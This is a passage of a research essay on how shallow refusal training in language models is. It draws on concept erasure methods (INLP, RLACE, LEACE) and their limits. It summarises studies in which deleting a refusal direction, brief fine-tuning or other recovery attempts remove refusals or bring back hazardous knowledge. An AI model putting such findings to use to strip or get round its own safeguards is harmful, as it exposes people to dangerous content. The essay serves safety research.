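# What concept erasure research reveals about how shallow refusal training is

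## Refusal training and the meanings of "shallow"

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers apply it late, to a neural network that can already continue almost any text, including text that would answer those requests. Concept erasure, which comes from a separate area of machine learning, removes a chosen attribute, such as the gender of the person a text describes, from a network's internal representations. Researchers then test whether the attribute is really gone. A chat model may decline a request that its base model (the same network before it was trained to follow instructions or refuse) would have answered. Both areas of research bear on whether the chat model has lost the ability to answer or has only learned to decline.

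Here, a model's willingness means only what it does in ordinary use. For ability, Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt a definition from the philosophy of human abilities: a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". One failure therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a capability. Their examples include refusals. A model that declines a question under one prompt and answers it under another had the capability all along. A correct answer isn't always evidence of a capability either, since a model told to answer 57 to everything will get 23 + 34 right without being able to add.

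Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture, and treat the prompt and the procedure for choosing words as background conditions. So if a model refuses a request but answers it under a different prompt, the answer is evidence about the model that refused. Further training changes the parameters, so an answer that appears only afterwards is, strictly, evidence about a different model, and applying the conclusion to the original requires further argument.

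A model that knows no chemistry and a model that knows plenty but declines to share it both give harmless replies. *SoSBench* (2025), a safety benchmark covering six scientific domains, therefore sorts harmless replies into "Harmless-Unknown" and "Harmless-Known", and finds that most are "Harmless-Known". However, this sorting relies on whether the model indicates that it can answer, which is rather weak evidence of what knowledge is stored in its parameters. The obvious next step is to examine the model's internals, which requires defining some terms.

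### From pretraining to refusal

In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, or weights, to improve its prediction of the next token. Given "The capital of Norway is", it learns to put a high probability on "Oslo". The result is the base model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Some of that knowledge is dangerous because the training text includes dangerous information.

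Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model's behaviour safe. Refusal training is the part that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. For example, a developer might pair a request for help with stealing a neighbour's parcels with the reply "I can't help with that", and adjust the weights until replies of that kind become likely. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) contrasts safety training with unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge regardless of context, whereas safety training leaves the capability in place and teaches the model to use it selectively, depending on how legitimate a request looks. In practice, unlearning can fall short of this aim, and many methods only mask the knowledge they target.

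The gap between ability and willingness may be tolerable while a model runs only on its developer's servers, since the developer can watch for misuse and add filters. The gap matters far more for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run, inspect and change. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues found had more than 3 million downloads a month from one hosting site. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Nobody can do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b. Users can also switch off any filter shipped with the model, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights. Open and closed models can both refuse, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges such safeguards much easier to remove when the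 weights are public.

Inside the network, text passes through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers called a representation. At some layer, "The soup was cold" might become four thousand numbers, few of which mean anything by themselves. Directions in the space of these numbers tend to be more informative. For example, subtracting the average representation of many happy restaurant reviews from the average for angry ones gives a direction along which anger varies, and a new review's position along that direction roughly indicates how angry it is. The refusal direction is found the same way, by subtracting a chat model's average representation of harmless requests from its average for harmful ones.

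A probe also reads an attribute from representations, but it learns to do so from labelled cases. It is a small classifier that a researcher trains on, for instance, a thousand reviews marked angry or happy, and then tests on new ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against reading too much into a probe's success. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but later layers may never use it.

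### Four claims under one word

"Shallow" is the standard complaint about refusal training, and it covers at least four separate claims.

The best known concerns the opening words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call alignment shallow if it changes the base model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens. Let $x$ be a request, $h$ a harmful answer to it, $h_1$ the answer's first token and $h_{>1}$ everything after that. The probability $\pi$ that the model gives this answer is

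$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can push the first factor to zero and leave the second at one. The harmful answer then never appears in testing, although the model would complete it with certainty if it ever produced the first token. Qi and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers for training don't start helping with a crime and then refuse partway through, and a model that always opens with an apology rarely produces partly harmful drafts that training could penalise. It is unclear how general the pattern is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, points out that the evidence comes from particular models, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model in which training spread the change over a longer passage of assessment before the reply.

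Other researchers consider refusal shallow because it depends on so few directions in the model's activations that removing them stops it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that removing one direction was enough in 13 chat models, while *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found one direction insufficient in the larger Qwen3 models. Neither result implies anything about the role of a response's opening words, since a model's refusals could all depend on a single direction that affects every token it writes.

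Refusal can also be shallow in the sense that it isn't durable and a little further training undoes it. This claim is vague until someone specifies the training. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) measures how far a behaviour is suppressed straight after training, how far it returns after more training, and how much general ability the model keeps. The further training uses either the kind of data that first produced the behaviour or ordinary reasoning problems. For an open-weight model, these correspond roughly to a user who tries to remove the safeguard and one who breaks it by accident. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models that had only learned to decline recovered the suppressed information within a few steps, faster than models that had gone through unlearning.

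Finally, refusal training may leave the underlying knowledge in place. This claim has a more general ancestor, the superficial alignment hypothesis, on which a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and later training mostly selects a format. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, complain that nobody had defined its terms. Some defenders had pointed to how few training examples it takes to adapt a model, others to how few parameters need to change, others to how much a good prompt can do alone. Their remedy is to measure all of these in bits. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

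$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can call on the model. Adaptation is superficial if a task that would need a very long program from scratch needs only a short one given $\theta$. On some tasks 151 kilobytes sufficed for strong performance. But base models often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. So knowledge can be present and still expensive to reach. Their tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following. Nothing in the definition prevents someone from asking how many bits it takes to get a correct answer out of a model that refuses, which would turn "shallow" into a quantity.

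In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. They found that reasoning keeps improving as post-training examples accumulate, and that post-training can help a model take in new knowledge. The hypothesis may fit safety most closely. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), superficial changes to a base model were enough to reproduce safe behaviour but fell short on mathematics and factual questions. The argument about refusal depends on only a narrow part of the hypothesis, that refusal training removes no knowledge. This could be true even if post-training in general adds a great deal.

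An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true of a model while others are false. Two models both refuse to explain how to forge tickets for an imaginary railway. Model A can stop partway through such an explanation at any point, and its refusals depend on dozens of directions. But it retains information about the tickets and can pick out the correct watermark in a multiple-choice quiz. After a little further training, it gives fully accurate explanations again. Model B refuses with one stock phrase at the start of its response, and this depends on a single direction. However, its developer has removed all its information about the tickets, using a hypothetical method that works perfectly. Further training removes the stock phrase just as quickly, and B then gives long, fluent explanations, but tickets made by following them would not pass as real.

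Model A is deep in its tokens and directions but shallow in its knowledge, and Model B is the reverse. Both fail a durability test that counts refusals, but B passes one that counts correct answers. Researchers who use a relearning test, which trains a model briefly to see how quickly supposedly removed knowledge returns, have to choose which to count. Roughly half of Model A's properties have been produced in a real model. Qi and colleagues trained a chat model to return to refusing after a harmful start, which extended its safety training well past the opening tokens. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break that training, though often less completely than before.

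### Two uses of erasure

Erasure research is relevant to refusal in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both involve a chat model, a harmful request and something that may have disappeared.

One comparison treats refusal training as an attempt to erase harmful capability. The attribute to be erased is the dangerous knowledge, and researchers can test refusal training as they would any erasure method, by checking whether a fresh probe can still read the attribute, whether another way of asking can bring it out, and how fast it returns under further training. This standard is demanding because linear erasure edits representations until no linear probe can learn to read the attribute from them, and developers never designed refusal training to achieve that. The comparison is still fair whenever someone relies on refusals to keep knowledge out of reach. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024)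 made it directly in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They used the same recovery attempts on a refusal-trained model and two unlearned ones, and recovered much of the hazardous knowledge from each. Such tests bear on whether the knowledge stayed in place and, when they involve retraining, on durability.

In the other use, researchers erase refusal itself. They remove one or more directions from the chat model's representations and see whether it still declines, which tests how many directions refusal depends on. The method can also provide evidence about knowledge, but only if someone checks the answers. Compliance shows only that refusal is gone, since Model B would comply too. If the answers are correct and too specific to have been guessed, the model had the capability while it was still refusing.

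Successful erasure would therefore suggest that refusals are deep if refusal training were erasing dangerous knowledge, but shallow if refusal itself were easy to erase. Neither result would measure depth in tokens, which concerns output probabilities and can be tested directly by comparing the chat model with its base model token by token.

There are three competing interpretations of this evidence. The first is that refusal is a thin layer over unchanged capabilities. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes a broad moral comprehension that forms in pretraining and a narrow gate that post-training adds, though what the gate responds to varies between model families. The second is that refusal involves more than one direction and that its depth depends on how developers train it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) argue this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, after three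 training methods gave the same base models different internal mechanisms for refusing. The third is that a safeguard lasts only if the model lacks the relevant knowledge, so the remedy is data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues read current work as suggesting that filtering out whole scientific domains builds durable safeguards, while filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, including refusal, does not.

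## What linear concept erasure guarantees

Both uses of erasure need a standard for when an attribute is gone, and linear concept erasure has an exact one. It grew out of research on bias, which aimed, for example, to stop hiring software from using an applicant's gender when it could be read from a representation of their CV. The standard covers only linear readers, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. For these readers, there is a proof of when erasure has succeeded and a formula that achieves it with the smallest possible edit.

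### From repeated projection to a formula

Early attempts removed directions that researchers had picked by hand, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", but gender was still easy to predict from what remained. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which uses classifiers to find the directions instead. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the component of every representation that the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier until new classifiers fail. On GloVe vectors, an older representation that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, a linear classifier could at first tell male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy was 49.3%.

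For an attribute with two values, each round costs one dimension, and Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupied dozens to hundreds of directions. That turned out to be wrong, at least for linear readers. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, recast the problem as a game between a linear predictor with weights $\theta$ and an opponent who may delete $k$ directions:

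$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_n \ell\left(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\right).$$

Here $x_n$ is a representation, $y_n$ its label, $P$ a projection that deletes $k$ directions, and $\ell$ the predictor's loss, which the predictor minimises and the opponent maximises. The set of such projections is not convex, which makes it hard to optimise over, so the method, RLACE, searches a larger convex set that contains it.

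Deleting one direction from the GloVe vectors with RLACE brought a linear classifier's accuracy down to almost 50%, while INLP had not done so after deleting 20. Both methods were also tested on short biographies encoded as vectors by BERT, an early language model from Google. RLACE deleted one direction and cut the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% available from always guessing the more common gender. INLP had to delete about 100 directions to do the same, and the accuracy of a classifier that used the vectors to predict people's professions fell from 79.1% to 71.9%. With RLACE, it fell only to 78.9%.

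The dozens of directions therefore reflected how INLP works more than how gender is represented, and the same caution applies to counting the directions behind refusal. INLP removes more directions than necessary because it deletes the direction a classifier uses, which generally differs from the direction along which the two groups' averages differ. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced Mean Projection, which deletes the difference between the averages in one step. It hid gender from classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relations between words less. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) then proved that only the averages matter for linear erasure.

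### The equal-means theorem

Let $X$ be a representation and $Z$ its label. A linear predictor outputs $\eta(X) = b + AX$, and a constant predictor outputs the same $b$ for every $X$. $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if, for every loss that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A loss is convex if its value at the average of several predictions is at most the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the losses researchers normally use to train probes, are both convex.

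By the theorem, $X$ linearly guards $Z$ exactly when every class has the same mean, so that $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = z] = \mathbb{E}[X]$ for every value $z$. One half of the proof takes a few lines. For any linear predictor and convex loss $\mathcal{L}$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X), Z)] &= \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X), Z) \mid Z]\,\big] \\
&\geq \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid Z],\, Z)\big] \\
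&= \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z],\, Z)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X],\, Z)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line is Jensen's inequality, which is the definition of convexity applied to an average. The third holds because the average output of a linear function is its output at the average input. The fourth uses the assumption that the class means are equal. The last expression is the loss of a predictor that outputs the constant $b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ for every input, so every linear predictor does at least as badly as some constant one.

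The other half shows that unequal means always leave something to read. Suppose the label is 0 or 1, with $p$ the probability of a 1, and train a predictor with cross-entropy. The best constant predictor gives every case the probability $p$. Starting from there, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - Z)X] = p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 1]\big).$$

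If the class means differ, the loss has a nonzero slope at the best constant predictor, so a small change in the weights gives a linear predictor with lower loss.

Equal means are also the same thing as zero covariance between features and label. If $Z_j$ is 1 for members of class $j$ and 0 for everyone else, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z = j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big),$$

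which is zero for every feature and class only if the means match. This turns erasure into a problem about covariance, and recent work on steering models, such as *MidSteer* (2026), still starts from it.

The theorem also shows how many directions linear erasure needs. Two classes have one difference between means, so erasing one direction is always enough. For $k$ classes, $k - 1$ directions are enough. The refusal direction is the difference between the means for harmful and harmless requests, so the theorem already implies that deleting one direction can hide that distinction from linear probes at a given layer. Only an experiment can show whether the model then stops refusing.

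The definition covers convex losses but not accuracy. Suppose a feature is −1 for 90% of class A and 9 for the rest, while it is 1 for 90% of class B and −9 for the rest. Both classes average zero, so the theorem applies. Yet guessing B for positive numbers and A for negative ones is right 90% of the time. A probe trained with cross-entropy wouldn't find this rule, because the rare, extreme cases would raise its loss if it put any weight on the feature. Real representations are seldom this lopsided, but "no linear probe can learn it" describes the guarantee more accurately than "no linear rule exists".

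### The LEACE formula

Many edits make the class means equal. Replacing every representation with zeros would do it. Belrose and colleagues looked for the edit that changes the representations least, measured by mean squared distance, among all affine edits (those that multiply by a matrix and add a constant). Their answer, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

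Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts $\mathbb{E}[X]$ to centre the data at zero. Multiplying by $W$, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of $X$, then whitens the data, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two features correlate. $\Pi$ projects the whitened data onto the directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The result is the part of $x$ that a linear model could use to predict the label, and the last step subtracts it from $x$.

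With a single two-valued label and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies. Write $\mu$ for the mean of $X$ and $v$ for its covariance with the label, which points along the difference between the class means. Then

$$r(x) = x - \frac{v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}\; v.$$

Up to scale, the fraction is the best linear prediction of the label from $x$. LEACE uses all the features to estimate how much of the label is present, then subtracts that amount along $v$. Plain orthogonal projection removes everything along $v$, including variation unrelated to the label.

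A two-feature example shows the difference. Let the label $z$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let $u$ be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the features be $x_1 = z + u$ and $x_2 = u$. Only $x_1$ covaries with the label, so $v = (1, 0)$. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

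which makes the fraction equal to $x_1 - x_2$, or exactly $z$. LEACE subtracts $z$ from the first feature and leaves the second alone, so $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(u, u)$. The mean squared change is $\mathbb{E}[z^2] = 1$. Orthogonal projection sets the first feature to zero and gives $(0, u)$, at a cost of $\mathbb{E}[(z + u)^2] = 2$.

INLP does worse than either. A classifier predicts $z$ perfectly from $x_1 - x_2$, and deleting that component leaves both features equal to $u + z/2$. These features still partly predict $z$, so INLP runs another round and deletes the only direction left, which removes $u$ along with $z$.

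LEACE and orthogonal projection both remove $z$ completely here and keep $u$ in the second feature, so a new linear model trained on the edited features would do equally well with either. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this holds generally for projections that send the same directions to zero, provided the new model is unregularised and trained to its optimum. LEACE's smaller edit matters when the layers that use the features stay fixed, as they do when researchers edit a language model's representations without retraining it. If a later layer has learned to treat $x_1$ as a rough copy of $u$, LEACE gives it a perfect copy, while orthogonal projection gives it zero.

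### What the tests found

Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE to the BERT biographies. Linear classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance, while their accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also measured the gender gap in true positive rates, which for surgeons is the difference between the shares of female and male surgeons whom the classifier correctly labels as surgeons. Combined over all professions, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

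This second result is less secure than the first. Refitting the profession classifier to the edited vectors brought accuracy back up slightly, to 78.1%, but the gap also rose again, to 0.158. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only that the average output of any linear predictor is the same for men and women overall, not within each profession.

He and colleagues proved that the two goals can conflict. Suppose there are equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, women are 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons, and a linear score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, regardless of gender. Women then average 0.8 on this score and men 0.2. An eraser that makes these averages equal while keeping the same distance between the professions has to lower women's scores relative to men's. Female nurses might end up at 0.7 and male nurses at 1.3, which makes gender readable among nurses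 when it wasn't before. Avoiding this requires losing the linear distinction between the professions too.

The next test was about how language models use grammar. Earlier researchers had used INLP to remove information about part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. With 18 categories, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, nearly half of the 768 in each representation, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the number the theorem predicts.

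The choice of eraser changed the conclusion about where the model uses grammar. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. INLP deletes hundreds of dimensions, which hurts a model whatever those dimensions encode, so relying on INLP alone would have led an experimenter to the wrong part of the network. Linear probes detect part of speech best at earlier layers, so a model doesn't necessarily rely on information where it is easiest to detect.

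Because LEACE's edits are small, Belrose and colleagues could also use it to erase an attribute from every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the input to all later layers, so they worked through the network in order. They fitted an eraser to the first layer's input, applied it, ran the edited representations through that layer, then fitted a new eraser to the result and repeated the process for each later layer. At some layers of some models, this made the representations grow without limit, because LEACE's projection can lengthen vectors. Blending in some orthogonal projection, which never lengthens them, fixed the problem and kept the guarantee.

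They scrubbed part of speech from seven models and measured how well each could still predict text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The table gives the results for the largest and smallest model in each family. Random erasure deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions. SAL is an earlier method that uses orthogonal projection. The last row gives the score of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

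| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B with LEACE raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure changed nothing. This is good evidence that the model depends on linearly readable information about part of speech. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. SAL erases the same attribute but raised the loss by 2.55 bits per byte, compared with 1.04 for LEACE, so at least about 1.5 of SAL's increase was collateral damage. LEACE presumably causes some too, since three of the four Pythia models did worse after it than a predictor that ignores context, and losing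 part-of-speech information shouldn't by itself make a model worse than that. The edits may have produced representations unlike any that the later layers received in training.

Part of speech is also a very broad attribute that applies to every word. Belrose and colleagues wanted concept scrubbing tested on much narrower attributes, with checks on whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Hazardous knowledge would be a difficult case because the method needs labelled examples. Labelling each word as a noun or a verb is routine, but it is unclear what labels would distinguish knowing how to do something from merely mentioning it.

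### Outside the guarantee

The most obvious gap in the guarantee is that it doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose one class takes the values −1 and +1 with equal probability and the other is always 0. Both classes have mean zero, so a linear probe can't distinguish them, but squaring the value identifies the class every time. Real representations also contain this kind of information. After INLP had reduced linear classifiers to chance on the GloVe vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy.

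*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to readers that use more than linear features. A reader that can use squares and products of features learns nothing if the classes also have equal covariances, a reader that can use cubes learns nothing if the third moments match as well, and so on. Each step requires a more invasive edit. The paper's quadratic eraser also treats each class differently, which can itself reveal the class, and some image classifiers performed better on the erased data than on the original data.

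Erasure can also target a particular kind of nonlinear classifier, but Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* that this protection failed against other kinds. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a method that can bring nonlinear classifiers close to chance, but gender becomes harder to recover only as the method keeps fewer dimensions of the representation. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier while leaving the rest of the representation intact. In the worst case, the attribute could be present in encrypted form.

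The guarantee also doesn't cover new data. LEACE makes the class means equal in the sample used to fit it, and those means are only estimates of the true ones. He and colleagues measured the difference on photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes and four vision models. A probe's score was how often it ranked a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so 0.5 is chance. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces. The remaining linear signal is small compared with what nonlinear probes recovered from the same representations, where they scored 0.863 to 0.903. It also shrinks with more data. When the original signal is strong, the squared difference that remains between the means is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the sample size. A linear probe's failure on the fitting data is not evidence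 of erasure, because the formula guarantees that failure.

Finally, editing one layer guarantees nothing about later layers, because each layer of a language model is nonlinear. If one layer's output has the −1, 0, +1 pattern, the next layer can compute something like a square, which makes the class means differ, so a linear probe works again. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) showed that even a simple classifier trained on guarded representations to choose among several categories can reveal the erased attribute through its predictions. Concept scrubbing removes whatever is linearly readable about the concept at the input to each layer, but the layer can still use information in nonlinear form. Belrose and colleagues suggested building scrubbing into training, but left open whether a network trained that way would learn to store the attribute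 in a form that linear erasure can't remove.

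## How erased attributes are recovered

A network that trains against an eraser might learn to keep the attribute in a form the eraser misses. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found something similar in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, five years before LEACE. They trained small networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and used a second classifier to train the networks to discard the author's race, gender or age. The second classifier ended up guessing at random, but the networks' representations still contained the information.

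### A fresh reader

Each of these networks had an encoder $h$, which turned a tweet $x$ into a vector, and a classifier $c$, which predicted the task label $y$ from that vector. The second classifier, called the adversary, learned to predict the author's attribute $z$ from the same vector. Training pulled the two sides in opposite directions:

$$\min_{adv}\ L\big(adv(h(x)), z\big), \qquad \min_{h,\,c}\ L\big(c(h(x)), y\big) - L\big(adv(h(x)), z\big).$$

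Training adjusted the adversary's weights to lower its loss $L$ and the encoder's weights to raise $L$ while keeping the task loss low. Both values of each attribute were equally common, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The adversary's final accuracy was within four percentage points of that in every experiment.

Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors, with the same architecture and the same tweets as the adversary. The table compares the new classifier's accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the vectors of an encoder trained without an adversary.

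| Task | Attribute | No adversary | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the accuracy above chance for race in the sentiment task, and about a sixth for gender. The remaining signal is weak, and a 58% guess about one author's gender is unreliable. But the adversary's own score had indicated that almost nothing remained. The fresh classifier for race did even better on new tweets, reaching 59.7% in the sentiment task.

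This may happen because the encoder only had to beat the adversary's current weights, and it kept changing while the adversary was learning. If so, letting the adversary catch up should help. Elazar and Goldberg tried pausing the encoder's training against the adversary and resetting the adversary at intervals, but neither worked better than using bigger or more numerous adversaries. Using five adversaries at once lowered the accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. They also found that the tweets nearly all of the new classifiers labelled correctly tended to contain rarer words, perhaps because the encoder had seen too few examples of those words to remove the signal from them. Average accuracy close to chance can therefore hide a minority of unusual inputs for which erasure has failed.

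### Later layers

After an attribute is erased at one layer of a language model, later layers can recompute it. Amnesic probing, a method for checking whether a model uses an attribute, led to a direct test of this. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical attributes from BERT using INLP, which repeatedly trains classifiers and deletes the directions they use. They then examined how BERT's word predictions changed. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

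Erasing part of speech (12 categories) from the final layer reduced BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%, compared with 90% for the random control. Accuracy started so high because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. A probe detected with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but erasing that information slightly improved BERT's predictions.

To test recovery, they erased part of speech at one of BERT's twelve layers, let the remaining layers run, and trained a new probe at each of them. When they erased it in one of the first seven layers, the new probes came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their normal accuracy. Less was recovered after erasure in the later layers, and the new probes fell 17 to 46 points short.

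The pattern reversed when BERT had to fill in a hidden word. After erasure at the second layer, probes at every later layer were 33% to 42% accurate, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most common category. Elazar and colleagues left the reason open. One plausible explanation is that a visible word mostly determines its own part of speech, so a later layer can compute "noun" again from whatever still identifies the word as "soup". With a hidden word, the model has only the neighbouring words as clues, and the edit has presumably weakened those too. If so, erasure lasts when the model has also lost the other information it could use to rebuild the attribute.

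Both results are harder to interpret because INLP deletes far more than it needs to. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the word-prediction test with more precise erasers. BERT's accuracy without any edit was 94.1%. Each random control deleted as many directions as the eraser it was compared with.

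| Attribute erased | INLP | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 categories | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Grammatical role, 41 categories | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |

For two of the three attributes, deleting random directions did more damage than INLP, so the damage from INLP is no evidence that BERT used those attributes. LEACE did more damage than its control every time. For the 12 categories, LEACE removed 12 directions and lowered BERT's accuracy by 4 points, while INLP removed 240 directions and lowered it by 21 points. Mean Projection gave results similar to LEACE's.

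This comparison was about word prediction, not recovery, but it affects how to read the recovery test. After INLP has deleted a third of a representation's dimensions, a low score at a later layer may partly reflect general damage. More precise erasure preserves more of the information that later layers can use, so if anything it should make recovery easier.

### Nonlinear readers

Probes can be nonlinear too, just as later layers are. Take the earlier case in which members of class A are at −1 or +1, equally often, and members of class B are always at 0. Both classes have mean zero, so by the LEACE theorem no linear predictor can beat a constant one under a convex loss. Logistic regression shows what this means in practice. It gives each case a score $b + wx$ and converts the score into a probability of A. Write $\ell(s) = \log(1 + e^{-s})$ for the loss on a member of A with score $s$, and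 $\ell(-s)$ for the loss on a member of B. If the classes are equally common, the expected loss is

$$\tfrac14\,\ell(b+w) + \tfrac14\,\ell(b-w) + \tfrac12\,\ell(-b)\ \geq\ \tfrac12\,\ell(b) + \tfrac12\,\ell(-b)\ \geq\ \ell(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693.$$

Both inequalities follow from convexity. The minimum is at $w = b = 0$, where logistic regression gives every case a probability of one half.

The absolute value of $x$, however, is 1 for every member of A and 0 for every member of B. A neural network needs only two hidden units to compute it, since $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$.

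Even a linear rule does better than chance here if it is set by hand. Classifying everything above 0.5 as A is right in three cases out of four, covering all of B and half of A. The guarantee allows this because it concerns convex losses, not accuracy. A logistic model with the score $2x - 1$ follows exactly this rule, but it gives the members of A at −1 a probability of less than 5% of belonging to A. This raises the expected loss to 0.997, so training would move the model back towards the constant guess.

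Stopping nonlinear readers requires matching the whole distributions of the classes and not just their means. The density-matching method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* measures how far apart two distributions are by

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a, a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b, b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a, b)], \qquad k(x, y) = e^{-\|x - y\|^2 / 2\sigma^2},$$

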